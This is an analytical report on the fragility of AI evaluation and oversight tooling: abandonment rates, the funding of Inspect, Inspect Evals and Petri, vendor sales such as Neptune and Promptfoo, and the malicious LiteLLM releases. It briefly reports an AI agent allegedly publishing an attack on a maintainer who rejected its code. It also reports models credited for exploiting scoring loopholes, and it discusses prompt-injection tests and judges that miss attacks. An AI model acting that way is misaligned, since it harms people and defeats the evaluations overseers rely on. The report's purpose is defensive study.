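Users removed abandoned packages sooner when maintainers announced that they had stopped. At any given time, a project was 1.58 times as likely to remove a package with an explicit notice as one abandoned without notice, after adjusting for differences between the projects (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The notice may not explain all of this difference, since a maintainer who writes one may also suggest a replacement. But a notice takes a few minutes to write, and Miller and colleagues recommend it as a final act of maintenance.

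### The yearly risk for a company with ten tools

The npm result gives a rough idea of how often a company that uses several tools will lose one. If maintainers abandon 15% of packages over six years at a steady rate, each package has about a 2.7% chance of being abandoned in a given year (one minus the sixth root of 0.85). The chance that ten packages all survive the year is 0.973 to the tenth power, or about 76%, so a company that uses ten has roughly a 24% chance of losing at least one.

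*Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) found a far higher rate in Maven, the main registry for Java libraries. The study covered 403,048 libraries, both popular and obscure. It counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the last two years of a ten-year period, and dated the abandonment to its last release. Between 2015 and 2021, the yearly rate ranged from 20.9% to 24.4%. The next table shows the chance of losing at least one tool in a year at the npm rate and at a round 20%.

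| Tools in use | At 2.7% a year (npm) | At 20% a year (close to Maven) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 67% |
| 10 | 24% | 89% |
| 30 | 56% | 99.9% |

The abandonment rate for Maven libraries is probably too high for an established oversight tool. It includes libraries that hardly anyone used, and a library can go two years without a release because it needs no changes. Hasan and colleagues say some of the older libraries they counted as abandoned may simply have matured. But about a quarter of new Maven libraries had their last release within a year of their first, and many AI tools are also new.

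The 24% figure is calculated as if the risk were constant and every package had existed for all six years. Constant risk fits the npm data reasonably well, since abandonments were spread fairly evenly over the period. But packages that appeared later had less time to be abandoned, so the true yearly rate is somewhat higher, even before correcting for the cases that the definitions miss.

The calculation also assumes that the ten tools fail independently. If one person maintains three of them, the chance of losing at least one in a given year is a little lower, but the company could lose all three at once. On average it would still lose about 0.27 tools a year, or roughly one every four years.

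Applying the npm data to AI oversight tools is the weakest part of this estimate. The data describe JavaScript packages between 2015 and 2020, while many oversight tools come from start-ups or grant-funded teams. These teams can stop work for reasons that rarely affect a volunteer project, such as a sale or the end of a grant, and they have to keep up with models that change every few months. But investors and AI companies are spending heavily in this area, which may keep some tools going that volunteers would have dropped. For a company that relies on very small suppliers, 24% is more likely to be too low than too high, because several studies have found a higher risk of abandonment among projects with a low truck factor, as Panter and Eisty (2026) note in *MALTA*.

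### Noticing in time

Many companies check whether their software is up to date by comparing the installed version with the newest one available. This check doesn't detect when maintainers have abandoned a package, because a company that has installed the last release will always appear up to date.

Panter and Eisty scored the risk of 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. They based the score mainly on how recently and how often developers had changed the code, and partly on how quickly maintainers dealt with proposed changes. Of the 9,918 packages rated as low risk by a version check, 6,167 (62.2%) had a high-risk score.

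That percentage probably overstates the problem. Over a quarter of the packages had no commit history before the evaluation date, and Panter and Eisty treated these as unchanged for ten years. Some may be abandoned, but others may just have incomplete records. Panter and Eisty also tested the score without data on which packages maintainers had archived. In that test, 90.9% of the archived packages still scored as high risk, but so did 55.3% of the others. Some of those others really are abandoned, but a warning that applies to more than half of all packages isn't much help in deciding which ones to replace.

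A slowdown in releases can be an earlier sign, but a weak one. In the Maven study, the most common release pattern among abandoned libraries was a fast start, a slower second quarter of the library's life and then almost no releases. Hasan and colleagues found this pattern in 5.7% of the abandoned libraries they could analyse and 2.8% of the active ones. About a fifth of abandoned libraries had averaged more than two releases a month.

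Most developers discover abandoned dependencies less systematically. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu interviewed 33 developers who had dealt with one. Many noticed that commits had stopped or that nobody was answering problem reports. Others found a notice by chance while tracing an error. Roughly half described cases where they had not prepared, sometimes because they had too many dependencies to watch.

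Some interviewees had prepared well. One team assigned a "sustainability engineer" in each work cycle, whose duties included finding dependencies the team could remove. Several developers had written a thin layer of code between their product and a dependency, so that replacing the dependency would mean changing one part of the program. Miller and colleagues report that this seemed to work relatively well. An insurer could do the same by having its claims assistant call the insurer's own function, which then calls whichever content classifier it currently uses.

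AI coding agents can make software easier to replace. Miller (2026), in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software*, expects them to help find alternatives, write migration guides and build these intermediate layers. Agents can also do routine maintenance, which could let a small team support more software. They will probably help less with judging a replacement. An agent may be able to connect a new classifier in an afternoon, but someone still has to decide whether it blocks the right requests.

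AI also adds to maintainers' work. Miller describes how the maintainer of curl, a networking tool installed on about 20 billion devices, shut down a programme that paid for reports of security flaws. By late 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports were legitimate, and the rest were AI-generated fabrications. In February 2026, a volunteer for the Python charting library Matplotlib rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent allegedly published a blog post attacking him. A few weeks of such incidents could make a project's only maintainer quit.

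### Software that seems finished

Some developers argue that abandonment often doesn't matter, because working software will keep working. Interviews with 33 developers give this view some support. None had suffered a security incident because of an abandoned dependency, and most of their concerns were about what might happen later. One developer, whose employer had run for years on an unsupported dependency without much trouble, saw little reason to replace software that is complete, doesn't interact with other software and doesn't become insecure.

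Another interviewee disagreed, saying that users of an abandoned package have to prepare for a failure even if none has happened yet. Some interviewees had also run into concrete problems. One team had to replace a core dependency before it could move its product from Python 2 to Python 3, because the old one didn't work with Python 3.

How much a package's abandonment matters depends on the package and how a project uses it. Miller, He and colleagues interviewed 22 open-source maintainers for *Designing Abandabot* and found four things that made abandonment matter more to them: the project used the package in many places, the package had few alternatives, it did something important, or the software around it kept changing. A package like left-pad, which adds characters to the start of a piece of text, can go without maintenance for a long time, but a parser for TypeScript has to be updated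 as that programming language changes.

The researchers turned these factors into Abandabot-Predict, a program that uses a language model to predict whether losing a package would matter to a given project. They compared its predictions with the judgments of 124 maintainers, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. The program scored 0.68 when the maintainers judged without help and 0.84 after they had read its reasoning. The second score may be higher partly because people tend to agree with explanations they are shown. A tool like this could still spare users hundreds of warnings about packages they could safely ignore.

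A few oversight tools need little further work once they are written. A program that writes log entries to a file in a fixed format may run for years without changes, and so may a scorer that checks a model's arithmetic answers against a list of correct ones. Most others depend on things that other people change, such as attack methods, the format of a model's tool calls or, in the case of Gray Swan's mislabelled results, a default setting.

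Developers may also underestimate how much these tools matter. Some of the maintainers Miller and colleagues interviewed weren't worried about losing packages they used only for testing, since the finished product would still work. Others cared a great deal, because they had made guarantees to users that depended on those tests. An evaluation suite is also a testing tool, so a company that ranks its dependencies by whether its product would stop working without them will rank the suite near the bottom. If the suite's maintainers leave, the company can keep releasing models or products, but it will have less and less reason to trust the scores.

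## Who maintains the shared tests for frontier models

Organisations that test the most capable AI models often use the same free software, so trouble at one maintainer can affect several of them at once. One of these shared tools, Inspect, is a framework that gives a model questions or tasks, along with tools and a closed environment to work in, and scores the results. Inspect Evals, also shared, is a library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. A third, Petri, uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour, such as deception.

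### Inspect, Inspect Evals and Petri

JJ Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). AISI released it as open-source software in May 2024. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) names AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, as Inspect's current developers.

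The framework needs constant work. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), a download page for Inspect, lists 93 releases between 1 January and 26 September 2026, about one every three days. It also lists 41 other packages that Inspect directly depends on. Much of the work is keeping up with changes made by AI companies. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records two such repairs in a single October release. One fixed Inspect's connection to Claude, which a new version of Anthropic's programming library had broken, and the other adapted Inspect to a different interface for Perplexity's models.

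METR runs its evaluations on Hawk, a platform it built around Inspect. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research switched to the shared framework even though it expected to wait longer for new features, since the maintainers might have other priorities, and thought converting its existing tests might take weeks. If work on Inspect ended, Apollo and other users would probably need weeks of similar work to move to another framework.

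AISI created Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. In January 2025 AISI contracted Arcadia to manage the Inspect Evals library, while a different team ran Inspect. Jay, the library's head of technology and standards, called the structure "pretty confusing" when explaining it on an online forum.

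According to Arcadia Impact, some testers run tests from the Inspect Evals library to confirm that their own systems are set up correctly before they examine a new model, or to check an unusual result during the examination. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the library's version. A wrong score from the library can lead testers to trust a faulty setup or dismiss a real warning, even if the score never appears in a published report.

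Petri has a more direct role in release decisions. It came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A separate "judge" model scores the transcripts, as in Anthropic's own test suite. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

### The funding gap of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact appealed for donations on Manifund, a website for funding projects. By then the library had more than 90 tests, and its users included AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. The figures for the shortfall come from that appeal, so they are the estimates of an organisation asking for money.

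Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. AISI had budget constraints, and its £53,000 contract for September to November covered only 1.2. Part of the cut came from a new requirement to include value added tax in the price.

The team aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days. Arcadia estimated from past data that meeting its targets more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineers' work, presumably per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The estimate left out urgent requests, which sometimes came from prominent users who needed help within about a day. Arcadia said that without more money, it would have to let most reviews and bug fixes nearly stop or cut the managers who dealt with users and funders.

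It asked for $50,000, which would raise the three-month budget to about £90,000 and pay for roughly three full-time staff. The money came from regrantors, people a funder authorises to give away some of its money at their own discretion. Marius Hobbhahn contributed $10,000, and Neel Nanda provided the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should support the project in the long term, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Two governments' testing bodies were using the library, which needed these grants to keep up its maintenance for three months.

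Even with the extra money, only one of the six people listed in the appeal would have worked 40 hours a week, a technical lead due to start in mid-October. The others worked between 4 and 30 hours. One was also a senior engineer at a bank, and another was an honours student. AISI had paid for the library's development and maintenance, while the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). The project was a very small supplier that got much of its money from one funder.

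Arcadia had an incentive to make the shortage look serious, and the testimonials in its appeal describe good service. One contributor said reviews usually came within 24 hours. But six AISI staff and two CAISI staff sent the team detailed feedback that September describing problems that quick reviews wouldn't fix, such as tests that users didn't trust.

Inspect has also relied on individuals with uncertain funding. Duong, an independent engineer, planned to work on the Inspect projects for two months and stayed for seven. Five of those months were unpaid, and he was looking for his next grant. The maintainers accepted 56 of his changes. Meridian Labs based a package called Inspect Harbor on some of his work, and UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) directs users to that package for two well-known tests of AI agents, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. People who run either test this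 way would have no reason to know that he wrote part of the code.

### What the maintainers check

Many of the tests in Inspect Evals began as research code not meant for high-stakes use. When contributors convert a test to run on Inspect, they run leading models on it and compare the scores with published ones. Abbas and colleagues write that the maintainers investigate differences of more than 5%. These are fairly common because researchers often don't report details such as the exact model settings.

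To save money, contributors often run only a random sample of the questions, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data. A sample that small can't reliably confirm that two scores match. Suppose the published score is 60%, the sample has 100 questions, and the maintainers accept a difference of up to five percentage points. A correct copy of the test would fail about a quarter of the time by chance. If a coding mistake lowered the model's true score to 55%, the faulty copy would pass about half the time.

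The maintainers also have to repeat their manual checks whenever someone updates a test. Abbas and colleagues call this a substantial burden and hope to automate it. The checks are easy to postpone when time is short, because users waiting for a bug fix will complain, while a skipped check usually goes unnoticed. In its appeal, Arcadia said it no longer had the capacity for proactive work on quality.

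The feedback from users described the results:

- **Crashes:** errors in the code stopped some tests from finishing, and version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face package stopped some from working at all.
- **Silent errors:** some tests ran to the end with badly configured tools, or gave credit to models that had exploited a loophole in the scoring.
- **Unnoticed changes:** updates to other software altered how a test worked without anyone realising.

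Users couldn't fully trust the tests, so they ran their own checks on tests the maintainers had already checked. The library was supposed to end this kind of duplicated work.

### From an empty answer to a wrong conclusion

On 6 October 2026, Inspect's developers fixed a fault in two of its scorers, "exact" and "f1", which compare a model's answer with the correct answer stored with the question. Scorers like these first remove differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters or punctuation. According to UK AISI, the two scorers gave a perfect score when the correct answer consisted only of characters they removed, which left nothing to compare.

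Suppose a test of programming knowledge has 1,000 questions, and the correct answer to 100 of them is a symbol, such as "%", that the scorer removes. In September, a tester runs the test on a model that can answer 20% of the questions. The model gets 180 of the other 900 right and receives all 100 marks for the symbol questions, so it scores 28%. In October, the tester installs the new version of Inspect and tests the model's successor, which can answer 27% of the questions and scores 27%.

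The tester sees a drop from 28% to 27% and concludes that the new model is no more capable than the old one, although the new model has improved by seven points. If the company uses this test to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards against hacking, it could release the new model without them. The fault distorts low scores the most, so it would matter most on hard tests that models have only begun to solve.

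The effect on real scores depends on how many tests have targets like this, and there may be very few. Running the test on a program that answers every question with nonsense would have exposed the fault in the example, because the program should score zero but would have scored 10%. Inspect includes a stand-in model that could give such answers, and Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* already recommends it for testing code without calling a real model. The tester could correct the September score by running the repaired scorer on the saved answers.

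Inspect can also require approval for an AI agent's actions during a test. Until a release on 9 October fixed a fault in this feature, Inspect carried out the original action if an approver chose to modify it but supplied no replacement. It now rejects the action.

The developers do warn users about some changes. In the notes for the same release, they explain that some tests with images will now present the text and images in a different order, so their scores may shift. But few testers are likely to read release notes every three days. Many won't choose when to update, either. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 requires Inspect 0.3.285 or newer, so two people who install the same test library a month apart can end up with different scoring code.

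Version pinning, or fixing the exact version of a dependency so that it changes only when testers choose to update it, would prevent this. But it also preserves old mistakes, so a team that had pinned Inspect in September would still be giving unearned credit for empty targets. To benefit from pinning, testers have to review updates regularly and, when they install one, rerun the older models they want to compare.

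Old scores can be hard to reconstruct even when the test still runs, because a new run can't establish what an old one showed. Qin and Tong examined 124 tests from a fixed version of Inspect Evals and looked for the evidence behind a past result for each. They found enough for 14. Among the other 110, the main obstacle was missing results for the models being compared in 35 cases, and evidence that they couldn't tie to the claim in 47. Those 110 tests aren't necessarily broken, since Qin and Tong set a strict standard and many of the gaps may come from the researchers who published the original results.

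Qin and Tong also found that the meaning of a score can depend on how results are counted. AgentDojo tests how often prompt injection succeeds against a model. Under the published rules, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 27.2%. Another documented but disputed way of counting the same results gives 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order. They observe that choices like this often depend on what the maintainers know. If the maintainers leave without writing it down, later users may be unable to tell which rule produced an old score.

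### More tests, fewer outside contributors

By May 2026, the library had more than 120 tests. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* announced that from 8 May the library would no longer accept code for new tests, because maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable". Requiring specific software versions for one test could create a conflict with another. Checking every submission thoroughly also took too long.

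Researchers now keep new tests in their own repositories and add them to a register, where each entry points to an exact version of the code. An update to one test can no longer break another, and the central team has less code to maintain. But maintaining the tests now falls to the researchers who wrote them, and some will probably lose interest after they publish their results. Users can still download the same version as before, but the register doesn't ensure that anyone will repair the code when a model's interface changes. If a researcher deletes the repository, users may not be able to download the code at all.

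The register also has lower entry requirements than the old library. Its quality guidelines are optional, though the maintainers plan to show users how well each test follows them. Inspect Evals uses Anthropic's Claude to check that a new entry can run, matches its description and contains no obviously dangerous code. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections. These checks take little staff time, but they don't establish that a test measures what its author says it measures.

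In spring, the project's contribution guide still welcomed bug fixes from anyone. By 25 September, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) said the project accepted code changes only from people it had approved in advance. Everyone else could report a problem and upload the records of a test that showed it. The notice gives no reason, but it may have been a lack of time for reviews, since Arcadia had said in 2025 that reviewing contributions was a growing part of its work. A user without approval who can fix a fault now has to wait for the maintainers or keep a separate version of the code. Over time, fewer outsiders may learn the code well enough to take over its maintenance.

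The same notice names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the library's maintainer. Jay wrote earlier, when Arcadia still ran the project, that a restructure was under way. The download page still lists the UK AI Security Institute as the author, so someone who read only that line could easily assume a government body was responsible for repairs.

The new maintainer seems to be keeping up. The project went from version 0.22.0 to 0.30.0 in the two months to 23 November. In September it didn't support Python 3.14, the newest version of the programming language that the project listed, but by November nearly all the tests could run on it. However, frequent releases don't show how many people do the work or how long their funding will last.

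### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, whose other tools include Inspect and Scout, which analyses test transcripts. Promptfoo had earlier moved the other way, from an independent company to an AI developer.

The case for the move is that a company shouldn't control a test it has to pass. Anthropic could, for example, drop a scenario that made Claude look bad. Even if it never did, competitors and regulators would have to take its word for it. Meridian has no model of its own to protect, and other developers may be more willing to use a test a rival doesn't control.

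The move doesn't remove the risk of sharing a tool. If Petri's judge fails to detect a certain kind of sabotage, Anthropic and AISI may both miss it unless they choose different judge models or scenarios. Abbas and colleagues similarly warn that a central collection of tests like Inspect Evals could become a single point of failure, spread errors to everyone who uses it, and leave whole types of behaviour untested.

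Petri also depends on Inspect. For example, Meridian Labs has updated Petri to follow changes in how Inspect shortens long conversations. A serious fault in Inspect could therefore affect Petri, METR's platform and AISI's other tests at the same time. Having one organisation work on both tools makes it easier to keep them compatible. But if that organisation ran out of money, both would lose developers, although AISI could continue to work on Inspect.

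Anthropic's announcement doesn't give Meridian's staff size or funding, so it doesn't show whether Meridian is a very small supplier. Meridian has kept releasing new versions of Petri, but two engineers on a single grant could do that for a while. Meridian's independence also depends on who funds it. If AI developers provided most of the money, Meridian would have less freedom to publish a test that embarrassed them. A company that uses Petri to decide whether to release a model should ask Meridian how many people can publish a new version and how much of its budget comes from its largest funder.

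The handover is probably still an improvement for the largest users. Petri and Inspect are open source, and Anthropic and AISI have engineers who could maintain a fork if Meridian closed. Smaller research groups would have to wait for Anthropic or AISI to do so. If Anthropic maintained Petri, it would again control a tool that tests its own models, so Petri's independence depends on whether Meridian can keep paying its staff.

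## When a vendor is bought or closes

Anthropic could choose who took over Petri, but customers of a commercial tool usually have no such choice when its vendor is bought or runs out of money. Many hear about it only when the public does.

When a vendor is bought, the product often continues almost unchanged under its new owner. The buyer may instead absorb it into a larger platform, which customers then have to adopt to keep the same function. Some owners announce a closing date, which gives customers until then to export their data and find a replacement. Others publish the code and move the staff to different work. Customers can then run the unmaintained tool themselves, though a company that paid for a hosted service may not have the engineers to do so.

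These outcomes can follow one another. A buyer that keeps a product going for the first year may still absorb or close it in the third.

### Neptune's last three months

Neptune, a Polish company founded in 2017, made a tool for monitoring AI models during training. The tool collected measurements from each layer of a model, such as the gradients that determine how the model adjusts after a mistake, and stored them with the settings of each training run. Researchers could compare thousands of runs in its charts and find the ones that had gone wrong. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI tooling provider Neptune to enhance its model training workflows* (2025), Neptune said on its website that more than 60,000 AI researchers used the tool, some of them at OpenAI.

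On 3 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy Neptune. Verdict, citing The Information, reported that the price was under $400 million in stock. OpenAI wanted the tool for its own researchers and planned to build it into its training systems (OpenAI, 2025). The same day, Neptune's founder wrote in *We are joining OpenAI* that Neptune would wind down its services for everyone else (Niedźwiedź, 2025).

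Neptune closed sign-ups, stopped automatic renewals and promised refunds for unused time (Neptune, 2025). Customers of the hosted service had until 5 March 2026, 92 days after the announcement, to leave. Neptune gave them a program for exporting their data and, between 15 December and 17 February, published guides to loading it into competing products. It did not document how to export the model registry from an older version of the product until 11 February, about three weeks before the deadline.

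Neptune shut down its service at noon UTC on 6 March, 18 hours later than planned. It then deleted everything customers had left on its servers, including training runs, measurements, logs, uploaded files and reports. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* says there is no way to recover any of it.

Some customers ran Neptune on their own machines. Neptune's *FAQ* explains that their copies would keep working only while the licence key remained valid, and without support. Neptune also planned to delete the installation files from its download site on 8 March, so a customer that hadn't saved them could lose the tool the next time a server failed.

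This was a fairly considerate closure, but three months is a short time for a company to choose and approve a new supplier and move several years of records while its engineers are still training models. Some contracts give customers a longer notice period or rights that apply when a supplier changes owner, but customers have to negotiate these before a sale.

### What a later auditor would miss

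Suppose the insurer trained its own model in 2025 to decide which claims need a human reviewer, and kept the training records in Neptune. In 2027 a regulator asks why the insurer trusted that model. The insurer still has the model and can test it again, but testing won't show which data and settings produced it, what warnings the engineers saw, or how many other versions they rejected.

A good score is weaker evidence of accuracy when the team has rejected many other versions. If the team trained 40 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tested them on 500 claims, the best would score about 93% by luck alone, assuming their errors were unrelated. An auditor could see this from all 40 results, but one given only the best score would probably accept 93% as the true accuracy.

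Exporting the records in time solves most of this problem. The exported copy is still weaker evidence in one respect, because only the company being audited has controlled it. To guard against later tampering, the insurer could give its auditor a digital fingerprint of the files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them) on the day of the export. That wouldn't prove that the records were complete on that day.

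Deletion also protected Neptune's customers. Some were presumably training models that compete with OpenAI's, and Neptune promised not to pass any customer content to its new owner. A customer might well prefer losing its records to leaving them with a competitor. The safest course is to export records regularly from the start, because a company whose Neptune expert has left may struggle to export them even with a generous deadline.

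### OpenAI buys a tool that tests its models

Promptfoo attacks an AI application through its chat window or API and learns from the attacks that succeed. It can also compare models from different developers on the same questions. The company had raised about $23.4 million and, according to The Next Web, listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026, and Promptfoo joined the company a week later. OpenAI (2026) said it would put Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents inside companies, and keep developing the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders promised to keep maintaining the open-source tools, to support models from many providers, and to continue service for existing customers (Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*).

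These commitments cover whether people can still get and use the tool, but not who decides what it tests. An insurer that checked an OpenAI model with Promptfoo in February 2026 could tell its regulator that it had used an independent tool. If it repeated the check in April, it could no longer say so, even if the code and results were the same.

Ownership can affect results without anyone falsifying them. Promptfoo's staff decide which attacks to add next, which model judges the answers by default, and how quickly to support a competitor's new features. They could slightly favour OpenAI in any of these decisions without noticing. TinyFish points out that the default judge for attack tests already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and that OpenAI had not announced any separation between the open-source project and its own commercial product.

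A judge that favors its owner's model would be hard to catch. Suppose an insurer sends 1,000 attacks to each of two models, and 60 succeed against each. The judge overlooks 10% of the successful attacks on a competitor's model and 30% of those on its owner's. It reports 54 successes against the competitor's model and 42 against its owner's, so the owner's model looks safer. If the insurer's staff read 100 of the answers the judge marked as safe for each model, they would find on average about one overlooked attack for the competitor's model and two for the owner's, too few to reveal a bias. It would be better to have another company's model judge all the answers again, and then read only those on which the two judges disagree.

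No one has shown that Promptfoo has a bias like this. Its default judge was an OpenAI model so soon after the announcement that the choice was probably made before the sale, and users can configure the grading themselves. The code is also public, so a competitor could find and publicise a change that favoured OpenAI. That protection is weaker for the commercial product because customers can't inspect all of it.

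Some buyers will care about the owner's incentives even if the results are sound. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using several developers' models will prefer a tester with no apparent reason to favour one of them. Ganglani's *LLM Eval Frameworks Compared* (2026) likewise advises engineers to consider neutrality when choosing a tool. It notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was by then urging the industry to measure progress by perplexity, roughly how well a model predicts text, while OpenAI owned a major tool for measuring other things.

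OpenAI applies conflict-of-interest rules to some of its testers. In November 2026, it published protocols for outside organisations that examine its models on site, which cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Similar rules for Promptfoo could, for example, give outsiders a say in which attacks the tool includes and which model judges them.

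### Promptfoo since the sale

OpenAI has so far kept its promises about access. In April, Promptfoo had the same permissive licence and could still compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and others. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), a directory of security tools, lists a new release on 25 October and code changes on 9 November, eight months after the announcement.

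The purchase had a less expected effect on users of OpenAI's own testing product, Evals. On 3 June, OpenAI told them it would shut Evals down on 30 November and that they should move to Promptfoo. They got 180 days, about twice as long as Neptune's customers got.

Moving from Evals to Promptfoo takes some work. OpenAI (2026) describes how users can rebuild each test by hand, and warns that some scores may differ between the two systems. It advises them to check any rebuilt grader, especially one that uses a language model as a judge, before relying on it to detect whether a product has got worse. One user on OpenAI's forum couldn't find an export button that the guide had apparently mentioned (cboisen, in *Deprecation notice*). Promptfoo results are also separate from earlier Evals results, so a team that wants to compare this year's product with last year's should run both through the new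 test.

Even users who stay with Promptfoo may not be able to compare their new results with their old ones. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026. A team that still uses GPT-5 as its judge will have to choose another model, and its scores may change even if its product hasn't.

### Other sales, and how often they happen

Security companies have been buying AI specialists throughout 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, calls bringing AI tools in-house a theme of much of the year, and Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed another purchase of an AI security company in September. The table below lists Neptune, Promptfoo and Evals with three testing companies whose sale dates come from Agent Security Index.

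| Announced | Tool | Event | Product in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | SPLX, attack tests for AI agents | Sale to Zscaler | Still on offer, under Zscaler |
| 3 December 2025 | Neptune, training monitor | Sale to OpenAI | Hosted service closed in March 2026; OpenAI keeps the technology for its own use |
| 9 March 2026 | Promptfoo, attack tests and evaluations | Sale to OpenAI | Open-source project continues; OpenAI is adding the technology to Frontier |
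| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI Evals, evaluations | Closure by its owner | Shutdown date of 30 November; OpenAI refers users to Promptfoo |
| 4 August 2026 | Enkrypt AI, attack tests and filters | Sale to Anaconda | Still on offer, with public prices |
| 3 November 2026 | Dreadnode, attack tests | Agreed sale to CrowdStrike | Still on offer; sale not complete by 9 November |

One of the five companies that found a buyer has closed its product to outside customers. Five sales are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72% (a 95% confidence interval). They aren't random, because sales to well-known buyers get more coverage than small companies that shut down without an announcement. It is also too early to know the long-run outcome of the most recent sales, because Anaconda, for example, has owned Enkrypt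 AI for only about four months.

Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) covers the 83 tools in its directory on 24 October. Of these, 23 had a record of an acquisition, and for 14 of those the first record dated from 2026. That is 17% of the directory in just under ten months, or about a fifth in a full year. At that pace, a company using ten such tools would see about two of them change owners each year.

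The estimate is rough. A directory of available tools probably leaves out many that have closed, and this one grew from 78 to 83 entries in six days, which suggests that it was still incomplete. Some of the 14 deals may also fall through. SecurityWeek tracked 13 deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024, but there is no total number of companies to compare those figures with.

Both numbers are uncertain, so they give only a rough estimate of how often customers lose tools. If a fifth of tools change owners each year, and between 1% and 72% of those sales end the product for outside customers, the yearly risk of losing a tool through a sale is between 0.2% and 14%. The npm abandonment rate of 2.7% a year falls inside that range. A customer can be fairly confident that several of its suppliers will change owners within a few years, but it can't confidently predict what share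 of them will disappear.

### When a richer owner helps

A sale can also save a tool. Promptfoo had 23 people, including its sales and operations staff, when it agreed to join OpenAI. A company of that size can stop work after one failed funding round. Its founders said that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on how models work internally, which an independent tester would struggle to get. Without the sale, customers who object to the new owner might have been left with a tool maintained by a smaller team or by no one.

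Large owners can also sell a tool to customers who would never have bought it from a start-up. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* describes how the security company SentinelOne sells the monitoring tools of Prompt Security, a start-up it bought, through its existing platform and sales network. A hospital that already uses the platform can add AI monitoring without putting a new supplier through legal review. More customers usually means more income to maintain the tool. Similarly, Anaconda, which sells a platform for developing AI, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

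But Neptune probably became more durable too, because its technology now has a rich owner whose researchers depend on it. Only the outside customers lost access to it. The buyer's motive is therefore a better guide to a customer's prospects than the buyer's wealth. OpenAI wanted Neptune for its own training work, and serving other companies would have distracted the team from that. It wanted Promptfoo partly as a feature to sell, so it has a reason to keep supporting business users, especially customers of Frontier. A company that uses Promptfoo mainly to test Claude or Gemini brings OpenAI little income, so it should have another tool ready in case support for competing models falls behind.

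## When a small supplier is compromised

A supplier can endanger its customers even if it stays in business under the same owner. Attackers who gain control of its releases can add malicious code to an update, which customers then install. This happened twice in 2026 to the gateway LiteLLM.

### What a gateway holds

The insurer's gateway stores access keys and is also a convenient place to put rules that should apply to every application. LiteLLM, the company behind the gateway software of the same name, sells it as "one control plane" for access, credentials, spending and audit data. The company also offers guardrails, which check the content of prompts and answers.

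An attacker who controls such a gateway could run up charges on the insurer's keys, read customers' questions, switch off the content checks and alter the logs. The gateway's filter, spending limit and log would all fail at once.

Ordinary bugs show how closely these functions are connected. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that if a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request it had checked, the gateway could write access keys into the logs in plain text. Two months earlier, an error in a price list made the gateway fall back to an old copy of the list without warning. For about 20 minutes, users of older versions could not track their spending on the newest models.

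### The malicious releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained code that searched a machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to a server unconnected with the company.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes how Trivy was compromised. In late February, someone stole a credential from Trivy's build system, which prepares new versions for release. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into Trivy. The program continued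 to scan normally, so its users saw no sign of trouble.

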